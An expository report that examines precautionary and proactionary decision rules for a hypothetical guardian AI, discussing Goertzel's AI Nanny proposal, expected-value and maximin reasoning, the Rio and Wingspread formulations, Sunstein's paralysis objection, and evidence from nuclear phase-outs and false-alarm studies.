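# Precautionary and Proactionary Principles as Decision Rules for a Guardian AI

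## What a guardian AI would have to decide

A guardian AI is a hypothetical AI with the authority and power to stop human activities in order to protect humanity. Some people who worry about existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, like the idea because they doubt that governments can keep up with technologies that could cause one. A guardian AI would need a decision rule, which is a procedure that takes the options, their possible outcomes and any evidence of how likely those outcomes are, and returns the options the AI may choose.

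Two families of rules that predate the current debate about AI are obvious candidates. The precautionary principle, which developed in environmental policy, favors protective measures before scientists have established whether a danger is real. The proactionary principle, which the philosopher Max More wrote in response, makes freedom to innovate the default and puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to restrict it.

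A guardian could include people as well as machines. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) describes a wider class called "existential safety systems". These are somewhat autonomous units, made up of people, automated tools or both, that exist mainly to protect the public from dangers on an existential scale. Some government agencies might already qualify. *ARCHES* emphasizes that such a system could make it safe to pursue other activities at scale, so a good guardian might allow more than it blocks.

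Suppose a laboratory is about to release a powerful new technology. Some specialists predict a catastrophe, others dismiss the idea, and hardly anyone outside the field can follow the argument. In *Beneficial Precaution*, a law-review article on uncertain technological dangers, Rubin asks what policy makers should do in this position. A guardian AI would face the same question with more power to act on the answer. It could not avoid the decision by waiting for the specialists to agree, because the technology would either go ahead in the meantime or be held back.

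Stopping has consequences too. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) calls for an "Off Switch" to preserve humanity's option of halting frontier AI globally, possibly for decades. It acknowledges that the switch could serve authoritarian ends, but says that careful design and multilateral enforcement should reduce this risk. A halt of several decades would also delay any benefits of the technology, including cures for people who would die without them.

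### Goertzel's AI Nanny

The best-known proposal for a guardian AI comes from Ben Goertzel, a longtime researcher in artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI with abilities about as broad as a person's. His *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011) imagined a powerful but limited AGI that would keep things under control while humanity worked out how to bring about a good Singularity. The Singularity is the hoped-for or feared point at which machines design ever better machines and change becomes too fast for people to follow. Under the Nanny, change would be slower. Goertzel called this a "Surge", a word he borrowed from Max More, who also wrote the proactionary principle.

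The Nanny's intelligence would be only "mildly" superhuman, but the gap Goertzel suggests is large, like the one between apes and humans. It would have access to online and physical surveillance systems across the world. It would control a very large force of robots and be connected to robot factories, buildings and self-driving cars. It would have explicit goals and choose the actions it calculated would best serve them.

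Two of those goals concern the world. The Nanny must help to abolish disease, involuntary death and the scarcity of useful things such as food, water and housing, and it must keep anyone from developing a technology that could stop it from achieving its other goals. The remaining goals concern the Nanny itself. It must have strong inhibitions against changing its goals, rapidly changing its own intelligence, and doing anything that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew about it in advance. It must listen to thoughtful people who suggest that it has misread its instructions. Within 200 years, it must hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI.

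Goertzel dislikes the idea and says so at length; he calls it odious, and compares it to government. His argument for it has five premises:

1. Nobody can practicably halt the exponential advance of technology.
2. As technology advances, individuals and groups can do more and more damage with less intelligence and fewer resources.
3. Humans will become less and less able to monitor technology around the world and to head off disasters.
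4. An AI Nanny is a significantly easier technical problem than an AI with a predictably high chance of launching a good Singularity.
5. A permanent or very long constraint on new technology is undesirable.

The fifth premise is a value judgment. The other four are empirical, and Goertzel considers them likely but not certain. The first premise, that nobody can halt the technology, seems to conflict with the Nanny's job of holding it back. The third premise resolves this conflict, because a smarter system with surveillance everywhere might manage what people are too slow and too scattered to do.

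The fourth premise looks weakest. A system that keeps its goals intact for two centuries, interprets them as its designers meant and then gives up power on schedule already needs much of what a reliably friendly superintelligence would need. Goertzel replies that goals are much harder to hold steady in a system that keeps rewriting itself, which the Nanny would not do. But he admits that specifying the goals precisely is a tough problem without a perfect solution. He answers only "Oops" to the worry that somebody might notice a fatal flaw just after the Nanny starts work, when nobody could undo the mistake.

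Goertzel is less troubled by the harm delay could do. If researchers worked out how to build a safe superintelligence after 20 years, humanity would have to wait another 180, but he responds that people would not be dying in the meantime and would be having a pretty good time. This response depends entirely on the Nanny abolishing disease and scarcity, so it would not justify the delay under a guardian that only blocked things. He calls the 200 years a somewhat arbitrary figure and says that if the hard problems remained unsolved at the end, one possibility would be to launch the Nanny again.

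*Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity* (Goertzel, 2012) makes the 2011 proposal more open-ended. It takes up the philosopher David Chalmers's suggestion that if no Singularity arrives in the next few centuries, the most likely reason is that humanity or its machines lost the will to create one. The AI Nanny is one way that could happen. In this version, the Nanny might delay the Singularity until people understand it better, or prevent it forever. Permanent prevention would be hard to reconcile with the fifth premise of the 2011 argument.

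For all its detail, the design lacks a standard of evidence. How probable must a threat be before the Nanny blocks a technology? Who loses if the evidence is inconclusive? Some new form of medical nanotechnology might cure thousands of diseases and might also, in the wrong hands, kill everyone. One of the Nanny's goals tells it to promote such a thing and another tells it to prevent it, and Goertzel gives no weights for trading them off. That is fair enough in an essay that presents itself as a sketch of a class of systems and not as a specification. But a real guardian would need the missing piece on its first day. (It would also need somebody to build it, and whether each rule would allow that is a separate question, which comes up near the end.)

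Goertzel now favors a different remedy from the one he proposed in 2011. In *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1*, he argues for an open, decentralized network of AI systems with no single owner. He keeps his first premise from 2011, that the world will not stop and nobody can make it stop. He thinks a benevolent, democratic world government that sets the pace of AI is a pleasant but unlikely idea. In *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, Shapira offered him an imaginary dial that would halve the time to every AI breakthrough. Goertzel said he would turn it up, partly because he expects his own group to get there first.

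Meanwhile, people are arguing over the decision without a guardian to make it. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called on the leading laboratories to slow down deliberately. Goertzel (2026), in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"*, recounts that Sam Altman and Elon Musk quickly signed on, the White House pushed back, and Beijing denounced the call as fearmongering. He grants that much of the worry is reasonable but objects that it is mixed with self-interest and a kind of elitism.

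### Chances, values and who has to prove what

Decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, supplies most of the vocabulary for comparing rules. The first distinction is about how much the chooser knows. In a situation of risk, the chooser knows the probabilities, as a casino does when it runs a roulette wheel. Stefánsson, in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*, also counts a choice as one under risk if the chooser merely deems it suitable to act as if she knew the probabilities. This matters for a guardian AI because whether a danger is a "risk" in this sense then depends partly on how far the AI judges it can trust its own probability estimates.

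Deep uncertainty is at the other end. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* defines it as a situation in which experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, how the system works, what the probabilities are, or how to value the outcomes. The probabilities matter most for what follows, so here the term means only a situation in which one can list the outcomes, at least roughly, but cannot give reliable probabilities for them. For example, when Shapira asked Goertzel for the probability of doom, Goertzel said that there was no rational way to estimate it and that, if he had to pick a number, he would pick π percent.

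Authors draw these distinctions differently, as *Decision Theory*, a formal treatment of the subject, notes. It uses "ignorance" for cases where the chooser knows nothing about the possible states of the world, and "ambiguity" for cases where she knows some of the probabilities but not all. A guardian AI would probably face ambiguity most of the time, with decent statistics on some dangers and almost none on the newest ones.

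When probabilities are available, the standard advice is to maximize expected value: multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the results, and pick the option with the highest total. *Decision Theory, Philosophical Perspectives* gives the example of a bet on a fair coin that pays $10 on heads and costs $5 on tails. Taking the bet has an expected value of half of $10 minus half of $5, or $2.50, and declining it has an expected value of zero, so the standard advice is to take it.

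The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) calls the general form of this idea, expected utility theory, the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality. ("Utility" is the number the theory assigns to an outcome to represent how good it is.) The entry lists four challenges to the theory: infinite or unbounded values, goods that resist comparison, imprecise probabilities, and aversion to risk. All four come up when a possible outcome is human extinction. It is not obvious that extinction has a finite negative value, or that anyone can compare it with cheaper energy on a single scale.

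Maximin, by contrast, means choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. The worst result of taking the coin bet is a loss of $5 and the worst result of declining is no change, so an agent following maximin declines. It would decline even if the coin landed heads 99 times in 100, because maximin doesn't depend on probabilities. Maximin often comes up in discussions of deep uncertainty because it can be applied with only a list of outcomes. *Decision Theory, Philosophical Perspectives* introduces it as a flawed strategy for the bet, but the cases that interest defenders of precaution are very different from a $5 bet.

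A guardian AI would also have to decide who bears the burden of proof, meaning which side must supply evidence and loses if the evidence is inconclusive. *Taking control* (2023), a set of policy proposals on extinction risk from AI, would place the burden on developers. Above a certain amount of computing power, a company would have to show affirmative evidence that its system was safe before going ahead. If the burden were reversed, a regulator would have to show that the system was dangerous. The two rules lead to the same decision when the evidence is strong, but to opposite decisions when it is weak, as it normally is for a new technology.

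Irreversibility is the last of the standard concepts. Goertzel illustrates this one too, by contrasting the release of a virus, which nobody can undo, with a hacked computer, which somebody can patch. Extinction is the limiting case, since no one would be left to repair the damage. A guardian's ban can also cause irreversible losses, because lifting it after 50 years does not help the people who died in the meantime.

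A guardian AI's caution can come from what it values as well as from its rule for choosing. A survival-weighted objective adds a bonus for humanity's survival to whatever else the AI values, such as health, wealth or knowledge. The bigger the bonus, the more of those other goods the AI will give up for a slightly better chance that humanity survives. An AI with this objective may still maximize expected value in the ordinary way. A formula given later shows how large the bonus must be to change a decision.

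### The running case

Rules that sound alike can lead to different decisions, so it helps to apply them all to the same problem. Suppose a guardian AI must either forbid a new technology or permit it. If it forbids the technology, humanity has a 98% chance of surviving the century, in a world worth 1. If it permits the technology, the chance of survival is 97%, in a world worth 2. Extinction is worth 0 under either option. These figures and the arithmetic on them are illustrative and do not come from any source.

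| Option | Chance of surviving the century | Worth of the world if humanity survives | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbid | 98% | 1 | 0.98 × 1 = 0.98 |
| Permit | 97% | 2 | 0.97 × 2 = 1.94 |

If the AI forbids the technology, a 2% chance of extinction remains from other dangers, such as nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. Permitting it raises that chance to 3%, an increase of half. In a population of eight billion, the added percentage point comes to 80 million expected deaths, not counting the generations that would never be born. The benefit of permitting the technology is a world twice as good for everyone who lives in it.

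The case is simpler than any real decision would be. The guardian cannot permit the technology with conditions, test it on an island, or ban it for ten years and then reconsider. It also has exact probabilities, which makes this a choice under risk. Some rules apply only when nobody can trust such probabilities, so for those rules this report uses the same case but treats its numbers as doubtful.

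Plain expected value favors permitting the technology, by 1.94 to 0.98. With the other figures held fixed, the chance of survival under permission would have to fall from 97% to below 49% before forbidding came out ahead. Alternatively, the technology would have to add so little that the world with it was worth less than about 1.01, instead of 2. The same two options will be used to compare the other rules, starting with the versions of the precautionary principle.

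## Weak and strong versions of the precautionary principle

The precautionary principle began in German environmental law as the *Vorsorgeprinzip* (literally "foresight-planning"), which West Germany adopted in the 1970s, first in its rules on air and water pollution (Ahteensuu 2008, *In Dubio Pro Natura?*). According to a 1984 German interior ministry text, the principle involved avoiding damage to nature in advance, doing research to detect dangers early, and acting before scientists have reached a conclusive understanding. *Interpreting the Precautionary Principle* (O'Riordan and Cameron 1994) adds that the German idea was broader than its English translation suggests, and that governments could use it to justify intervening in the economy and in daily life.

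The principle then spread through international agreements, whose wording varied considerably. Under the World Charter for Nature (1982), activities should not proceed where people do not fully understand the possible harms. In 1987, ministers from North Sea countries accepted that they might have to control dangerous substances before "absolutely clear" evidence linked the substances to damage. By 1990, they were prepared to act with no scientific evidence to prove a link. Two texts from the 1990s have since become the standard examples of a weak version and a strong one.

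### Rio and Wingspread, clause by clause

Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992) states a weak version of the precautionary principle. Under it, states should apply "the precautionary approach" as widely as they are able to. If an activity threatens to do serious or irreversible damage, they may not cite a "lack of full scientific certainty" as grounds for delaying cost-effective measures to protect the environment.

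The strong text came out of a three-day meeting that the Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN) convened in January 1998 at Wingspread, the headquarters of the Johnson Foundation in the United States. The 32 participants included scientists, lawyers and environmental activists. According to SEHN's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), they agreed that when an activity "raises threats of harm to human health or the environment", people should take precautionary measures "even if some cause and effect relationships are not fully established scientifically", and that the activity's proponent, "rather than the public", should bear the burden of proof. Their statement also calls for an open and democratic process that examines all the alternatives, including doing nothing.

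The philosopher Per Sandin compared 19 formulations of the principle and found that most share four elements: a threat, uncertainty about it, an action, and a command to take the action. *Five charges against the precautionary principle* (Sandin, Peterson and colleagues, 2002) combines these in one sentence: if there is a threat, which is uncertain, then some kind of action is mandatory. The table compares the two texts on these elements, as well as on cost and burden of proof.

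| Element | Rio Declaration, Principle 15 | Wingspread statement |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Serious or irreversible damage | Harm to human health or the environment |
| Uncertainty | Less than full scientific certainty | Some causes and effects not fully established |
| Action | Measures to prevent environmental damage | "Precautionary measures" of no stated kind |
| Command | Uncertainty is no excuse for delay | People should take the measures |
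| Cost | Measures must be cost-effective | Not mentioned |
| Burden of proof | Not mentioned | On the proponent of the activity |

The texts differ least on uncertainty. Both make clear that proof is unnecessary, but neither sets a minimum amount of evidence. Sandin and colleagues point out that most formulations share this omission. A rare exception is a 1985 Swedish chemicals law, which required a "reasonable scientific foundation". *The Precautionary Principle*, a commentary on the Wingspread statement, quotes a participant at Wingspread who spoke of a "reasonable suspicion". A guardian AI would need a more exact standard than either phrase, because someone suspects almost every new technology of causing some harm.

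Wingspread and Rio differ most on the command. Wingspread requires people to act, while Rio only rules out one excuse for inaction. Sandin and colleagues therefore call Rio an "argumentative" version, meaning one that restricts which arguments count, and Wingspread a "prescriptive" one. According to Ahteensuu, Sandin later said that Rio does not fit the four-part sentence at all. The European Chemical Industry Council endorsed a prescriptive version in 1995 but had moved to an argumentative one by 1999, perhaps because its members found that easier to accept.

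### From weak to strong, one change at a time

Suppose a factory wants to use a new solvent. Two studies suggest that it would wipe out the fish in a nearby river, and a third finds no effect. The regulator is considering requiring expensive filters. Under the Rio Declaration, the factory can argue that the filters cost too much for what they would achieve, but not that the regulator should wait until the scientists agree.

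Without the word "cost-effective", the Rio sentence would closely match one in the declaration that European ministers issued at Bergen in 1990, two years earlier. Under that version, the factory can no longer use uncertainty to argue against even the most expensive filter, but it can still object to the expense, and the regulator still has no duty to act.

Changing the command creates that duty. Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, discusses a version by the risk researcher Terje Aven, under which people should either take precautionary measures or not carry out an activity if its consequences could be serious and are scientifically uncertain. This version has no cost-effectiveness condition, so the regulator must do something about the solvent. A few sensors in the river might be enough, because the precautionary measures that Ahteensuu lists range from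 bans and moratoria to testing, labeling and requests for more information.

Shifting the burden of proof has a much larger effect. The factory may not use the solvent until it has shown the solvent is safe, so disagreement between the studies now counts against the factory instead of helping it.

One can also lower the threshold of harm, so that the rule covers a solvent that only gives a few workers a rash. In *Precautionary principle*, Ekman quotes a definition from the European Union's legal website that does not require the harm to be serious. Under this definition, if a policy or action might cause harm and scientists do not agree about it, nobody should carry it out, though officials may review the decision when they know more.

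Under the shifted burden, developers have to prove safety only up to some threshold, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*. The entry says critics are mistaken when they take the burden to require absolute certainty, which nobody could provide. It also reports a practical argument for putting the burden on developers. A developer that has to show its product is safe has a reason to look for problems, whereas it has a reason not to look if the product counts as safe until somebody shows otherwise.

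The principle can vary in many clauses, and authors draw the line between weak and strong versions in different places. Max More calls a version weak if it applies only to serious or irreversible harm. Aven's formulation covers only serious consequences, so it would be weak by that test, even though it demands action at any cost. Other authors go by the burden of proof, or by whether the principle prescribes action. Sandin and colleagues object to using "weak" and "strong" for this last contrast, because a principle that only limits which arguments are acceptable differs in kind, not degree, from one that requires action.

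*Justifying the Precautionary Principle as a political principle* (Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar, 2023) describes a common division into weak, moderate and strong versions. Weak versions only allow precautions, moderate ones count possible severe harm as a reason for them, and strong ones treat the mere possibility of severe harm as sufficient reason, regardless of its likelihood or the cost of the precautions. The paper gives the Wingspread Statement as an example of a strong version, which makes the statement sound more extreme than it is. The statement refers to cause and effect relationships that are "not fully established", which suggests that there is some evidence for them.

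Ahteensuu concludes that the labels are ambiguous and misleading, and that people should judge each formulation separately. That seems right, but the labels are too common to avoid. Below, the weak precautionary principle is the one in the Rio Declaration, and the strong one restricts any activity that may cause harm until the activity's proponents show that it is safe.

### Acts, procedures and beliefs

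The versions discussed so far are rules about what to do, but philosophers have also proposed the principle as a rule about how to decide and as a rule about what to believe. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy surveys many proposals of all three kinds. Daniel Steel and Martin Peterson, whom it covers, disagree about whether the principle can work as a rule for choosing actions.

Steel offers a template for choosing acts, with three blanks to fill in: if a threat meets a harm condition, and the evidence meets a knowledge condition, then take a recommended precaution. Users fill in the harm condition by choosing a safety target. They then pick the least demanding standard of evidence that does not make the rule recommend against its own precautions. Among the precautions that pass this check, they take the least burdensome. A guardian using this method could not act on just any suspicion,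 because if a faint suspicion were enough to ban a technology, a faint suspicion about the ban's side effects would be enough to rule out the ban.

Steel also defends a more general rule, the "Meta Precautionary Principle", that uncertainty must not be a reason for inaction in the face of serious threats. It applies to decision procedures and does not itself select an act. Cost-benefit analysis, for example, needs numerical probabilities and gives no answer without them. If officials then do nothing, uncertainty has become a reason for inaction, so under Steel's rule they should use another procedure. The rule would also exclude a guardian AI that maximized expected value but did nothing whenever it lacked good probabilities. It is less clear whether it would exclude one that acted on a rough guess.

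Peterson thinks the principle fails as a rule for choosing acts (a later section covers his proof), but he defends a version that applies to beliefs. He argues that decision makers, unlike scientists, should try to acquire beliefs that are likely to protect human health, and that it matters less whether those beliefs are likely to be true. This means accepting more false alarms to miss fewer real dangers. Scientists ordinarily make the opposite trade-off, because a false finding can mislead other researchers for years.

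People who keep discounting good news may end up with a distorted picture of the world. This would be serious for a guardian AI, which would use the same picture to choose its next intervention. Toxicologists have a milder practice that avoids the problem. To set an acceptable exposure for humans, they take the exposure that animals tolerate and divide it, usually by 100. They do not have to believe that humans are 100 times as sensitive, because the safety margin changes their decision without changing their estimate of the danger.

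### Is the weak version a truism?

The weak version is so undemanding that several philosophers doubt it requires anything. Stefánsson finds it hard to see the Rio formulation as more than a truism, because no reasonable decision rule would demand full certainty before recommending cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that everyone already complies with the weak version. Catriona McKinnon, a political philosopher, objects that a government could comply forever without taking any precautions. Even Sandin and colleagues, who generally defend the precautionary principle, think the Rio formulation forbids little more than arguing from ignorance, which logicians already treat as a fallacy.

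Steel replies that his rule about procedures is a real constraint because it rules out methods that officials routinely use. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also disputes Sunstein's claim on historical grounds. Regulators have often ignored unproven dangers, as they did with asbestos and lung disease, and proof often came too late to prevent severe damage. Some companies and lobbyists have deliberately kept questions looking open, a practice known as manufacturing uncertainty. Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar note that this has delayed action on serious threats to health and the environment. They blame the precautionary principle for enabling the practice, which is hard to reconcile with Rio, since Rio is meant to prevent people from using such doubt as an excuse for delay.

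The reply succeeds on this point, because a rule can be obvious and still be worth writing down if people with money at stake keep breaking it. But it does not answer McKinnon, because a government that loses one excuse can find another in Rio's own term "cost-effective". The term can mean the cheapest way to reach a target already set, which can be judged without knowing how likely the harm is. It can also mean worth the cost, which is much harder to judge without a probability. O'Riordan and Cameron come closer to this second meaning when they say that the chosen restraint should not be "unduly costly". If Rio requires precautions to be worth their cost, a company that may not say "nobody knows whether this is dangerous" can say "nobody knows whether the precaution is worth it", which is nearly the same argument.

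### Both versions in the running case

The precautionary principle applies to uncertain threats. When the evidence of a danger is conclusive, Sandin and colleagues call measures against it prevention, not precaution. In the running case, the chance of survival is 98% if the guardian forbids the technology and 97% if the guardian permits it. So suppose these figures are only best guesses, and specialists dispute them.

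Extinction is serious and irreversible, so the weak version applies. The developer may not argue that the technology should go ahead because nobody has proved that it adds a percentage point of danger. A ban can therefore be considered, but it may not be cost-effective. It would raise the chance of survival by one percentage point and halve the value of the world that survives. The expected value is 0.98 with the ban and 1.94 without it, so the ban is much worse by that measure. A guardian that put far more weight on survival might still favor it. The weak version is consistent with either decision, so the guardian would need another rule to choose between them.

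The strong version forbids the technology because the developer has to show that it is safe, and the best available estimate is that it raises the chance of extinction from 2% to 3%. More research could lift the ban only by changing that estimate. The size of the benefit makes no difference, so the guardian would still forbid the technology if the world with it were worth 200 instead of 2.

That result depends on both who bears the burden of proof and what they have to prove. The World Charter for Nature also puts the burden on proponents, but they must show that the expected benefits outweigh the potential damage. The technology would pass that test on the guardian's best guesses, but it would fail the Charter's other condition, that activities should not proceed until people fully understand their adverse effects.

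If the guardian applied the principle to its beliefs, it would exaggerate the danger and then decide in the usual way. By the same illustrative arithmetic, if it maximized expected value, it would have to multiply the one added percentage point by more than 49 before it forbade the technology, so a little pessimism would not change its decision.

Of these approaches, only the strong version is sure to produce a ban, because it is applied to just one of the two options. Nobody has shown that forbidding the technology is safe either, since doing so still leaves a 2% chance of extinction.

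## The objection that strong precaution forbids everything and moves risk elsewhere

The best-known objection to the strong precautionary principle starts from the fact that precautions are risky too. Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, argues that the principle's most serious fault is a lack of any guidance, because there are risks on every side of a decision. His argument goes like this:

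1. The strong rule forbids any step that creates a plausible risk of harm, unless somebody shows that the step is safe.
2. Allowing a disputed activity creates such a risk.
3. Restricting the activity also creates such a risk, and so does every policy in between.
4. Therefore the rule forbids every option, including the restrictions it was supposed to require.

Sunstein uses the word "plausible" to concede that a warning from just anybody should not trigger the rule, so he assumes a minimal threshold of scientific plausibility.

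The argument depends mostly on the claim that restrictions create risks, sometimes by taking away a benefit. Long safety trials for new medicines protect some patients from bad drugs but keep good drugs from others, so people could die whether trials are long or short. Restrictions can also push people toward substitutes with dangers of their own, as when a country that restricts nuclear power burns more coal. Even a restriction with neither effect costs money, and people with less money tend to be less healthy.

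Sunstein's example of arsenic in American drinking water combines several of these effects. A proposal to cut the legal limit from 50 parts per billion to 10 would have cost over $200 million a year. In the worst case, arsenic allowed under the old limit was killing more than 100 people a year, but the new limit might have saved as few as six. The Environmental Protection Agency worried that the expense would drive some people to private wells, where arsenic levels are high. The spending itself might also cause deaths. Low-end estimates suggest that one life is lost for every $7 million spent on regulation, which would come to almost 30 deaths a year. Another estimate is $50 million per life, or four deaths. Sunstein does not endorse any of these figures, and he notes that researchers dispute the whole effect. But the strong rule applies even when the evidence is disputed, so it counts against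 the new limit as well as the old one.

The argument is valid, so a defender has to reject a premise. They could say that the rule applies only to activities and that a ban is not an activity. The Wingspread statement can be read this way, since it puts the burden of proof on the proponent of an "activity". But Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, describes the strong version as putting the burden on people who create potential risks, and a regulator who keeps a medicine off the market creates one. A defender who exempts the regulator has to explain why a death from a missing medicine matters less than a death from a bad one. A later section covers whether some versions are also inconsistent in a strict mathematical sense.

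In the running case, the chance of extinction is 3% with the technology and 2% without it, so neither option is safe. If the strong rule applies to both options, it forbids both and leaves the guardian AI nothing to choose.

A defender might answer that the ban does not create the 2% chance of extinction, which would exist anyway, and that it lowers the risk by one percentage point compared with permission. That is correct, but the ban also halves the worth of the surviving world. If part of the missing half consists of cures for fatal diseases, the ban leads to deaths that the technology would have prevented. The strong rule covers any harm, not only extinction, so it forbids the ban because of those deaths instead. A guardian in this position would need a tiebreaker, such as "keep things as they are" or "choose the smaller harm", and would then use it to make all of its difficult decisions.

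### Why people overlook the problem

If the strong rule forbids everything, it is odd that so many people find it useful. Sunstein thinks some of them use it strategically, like European farmers who appeal to precaution to hold back American competitors that grow genetically modified crops. But he attributes much of its appeal to habits of thought that lead people to overlook some of the risks.

Loss aversion means that people dislike a loss far more than they like an equal gain, so the harm a new product might do bothers them more than the benefits they would miss without it. Many people also believe that nature is essentially benign, so they look for danger in human interventions rather than in the diseases or famines that those interventions might prevent.

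Vivid examples distort judgment too. Air travel worries the public more than heat waves do, partly because its dangers come to mind more easily. People may also react to how bad an outcome is and ignore how unlikely it is. During the October 2002 sniper attacks around Washington, many residents took precautions out of proportion to the danger. Some of these involved extra driving, which probably increased their risk. Finally, people tend to neglect a regulation's side effects because they focus on the problem it targets.

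Defenders of precaution can point out that officials may neglect dangers beyond the short term and that many people are unrealistically optimistic. Sunstein grants that the principle sometimes does good by correcting for these biases. But he replies that health and the environment are often at stake on both sides, and that the people who would gain from a new technology, such as poor people who need cheaper food, are also easy to neglect.

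In *Precautions & nature*, Sunstein writes that the principle helps "only if we blind ourselves to many aspects" of a situation. People get decisions out of the strong rule because they overlook half of the dangers. A guardian AI that noticed all of them and applied the rule literally would get no decision, because the rule would forbid every option.

### Deaths after nuclear closures

In 2002, Sunstein wrote that it was reasonable to think a ban on nuclear power would lead countries to burn more fossil fuel. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in March 2011, economists had two opportunities to test this.

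After the Fukushima accident, all of Japan's nuclear power stations stopped operating, fossil fuels replaced them, and electricity prices rose. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019) studied how this price increase affected deaths. Because the closures had raised prices, not a change in demand, they could treat the increase as something like an experiment. They found that people used less energy and more died during very cold weather. By their estimate, these deaths outnumber those from the accident itself.

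That comparison is not quite the right one for judging the closures, because closing the other reactors could only prevent future accidents, and nobody knows how many people those would have killed. The deaths also came about through electricity prices, so the government might have prevented some by subsidizing electricity in winter. The 2021 journal version of the paper has a more neutral title, *The unintended effects from halting nuclear power production*.

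Germany closed ten of its 17 reactors between 2011 and 2017, eight of them within months of the Fukushima accident. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2020) estimates what would have happened if the reactors had stayed open. Coal plants produced about as much electricity in 2017 as in 2010, but renewable capacity more than doubled over the same period, so the totals don't show the effect of the closures. The paper therefore uses a machine-learning model, trained on hourly data about power plants, demand, weather and fuel prices, to predict how much electricity each plant would have produced each hour with and without the closures.

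According to the model, coal plants and net imports replaced most of the lost nuclear power, so without the closures, the growth of renewables would have displaced coal. Jarvis and colleagues put the cost at about $12 billion a year, over 70% of it from deaths due to air pollution. The Washington Examiner's *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year* puts the cost of the added pollution at $8.7 billion a year. Dividing that by the 1,100 deaths gives roughly $8 million per death, so the total depends on the value the economists put on a life as well as on their model of the power grid.

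Jarvis and colleagues lowered their estimate to between €3 and €8 billion a year in the 2022 journal version, with most of it still from deaths due to air pollution. They conclude that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the risk or cost of a nuclear accident to think the phase-out worthwhile. *The German Nuclear Phase-Out*, by the campaign group WePlanet, gives a higher estimate of about 24,000 premature deaths in all.

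The German study tests Sunstein's argument better than the other study does, because it weighs the cost of the closures against the harms they were meant to prevent. In the 2020 version, even the largest estimates of the savings on accidents and nuclear waste fall far short of $12 billion a year. More than 81% of German residents supported the phase-out in a 2015 survey, which also fits Sunstein's explanation of why people fail to notice such costs. But both studies concern nuclear closures after the same accident, so they cannot show how often precaution backfires.

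### False alarms and ignored warnings

Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, searched the literature and interviewed experts to find cases where critics said governments had regulated a nonexistent danger. They found 88 and checked each one against scientific reviews. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence had shown with "high confidence" (at least 67%) that the risk did not exist.

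| Verdict | Cases | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Evidence shows that the danger was real | Acid rain |
| Jury still out | 32 | The evidence is uncertain or disputed | Mobile phones |
| Unregulated alarm | 11 | People raised an alarm but no government acted on it | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Risk defined too narrowly | 7 | Critics considered only one of several dangers | Nuclear power |
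| Risk-risk trade-off | 6 | Acting on one danger may create another | Nitrites in meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Regulators acted, and the danger was not real | Swine flu in 1976 |

Only four of the 88 qualified. They were swine flu, a 1977 American requirement to label the sweetener saccharin as a cancer risk, American regulators' long reluctance to approve food irradiation, and a 1971 decision to plant extra corn in case a crop disease returned.

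The swine flu case shows how a precaution can do harm. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at an American base fell ill, one fatally, with a new strain of flu similar to the one that had killed tens of millions of people in 1918 and 1919. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole population, saying that he would rather "gamble on the side of caution". About 40 million people had received the vaccine when officials suspended the program because of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare neurological disease. One in every 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people developed it, compared with fewer than one in a million unvaccinated people. The epidemic never came. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until signs of an epidemic were clearer, but the committee never properly discussed this.

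Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is no reason to avoid precaution, but their numbers support a narrower conclusion. The largest group is the 32 unresolved cases, which they don't count as false alarms because nobody has shown with high confidence that the activity is harmless. This definition puts the burden of proof on critics of regulation, and whether it belongs there is the point in dispute. In the 32 cases that the evidence did settle, the danger was real in 28 and not in four. That is still a good record for precaution, though the critics who supplied the cases did not choose them at random.

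The larger difficulty is that the response to a real danger can also do harm. Sunstein's objection to nuclear bans does not depend on reactors being harmless. Similarly, he thinks a ban on the pesticide DDT is probably justified in rich countries but likely to do harm in some poor ones, where DDT is the cheapest and most effective protection against malaria. Hansen and Tickner list "DDT and malaria" as a real risk, but that does not address the harm a ban could do. The 88 cases also leave out deaths from delays in approving medicines, one of Sunstein's main examples.

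They do discuss trade-offs between risks, and their best evidence is their account of nitrites. Meat producers use nitrites to prevent botulism, an often fatal kind of food poisoning. In the 1970s, scientists found that nitrites could form carcinogens in the body. A ban would have replaced a cancer risk with a botulism risk. Instead, American regulators in 1978 required less nitrite and the addition of vitamin C or a similar compound, which blocks the harmful reaction. Within a year of the start of monitoring, nearly all bacon was free of measurable amounts of these carcinogens, and the protection against botulism remained.

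Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2008), in *The precautionary principle and risk-risk tradeoffs*, reach a similar conclusion about a wider set of cases. They found that regulators could often have foreseen the new risk and avoided it by looking for safer alternatives. Looking for alternatives is good practical advice, and it probably applies to Japan's electricity prices, but it only helps when a third option exists. The running case has only two options, and a guardian AI would sometimes face real decisions like this.

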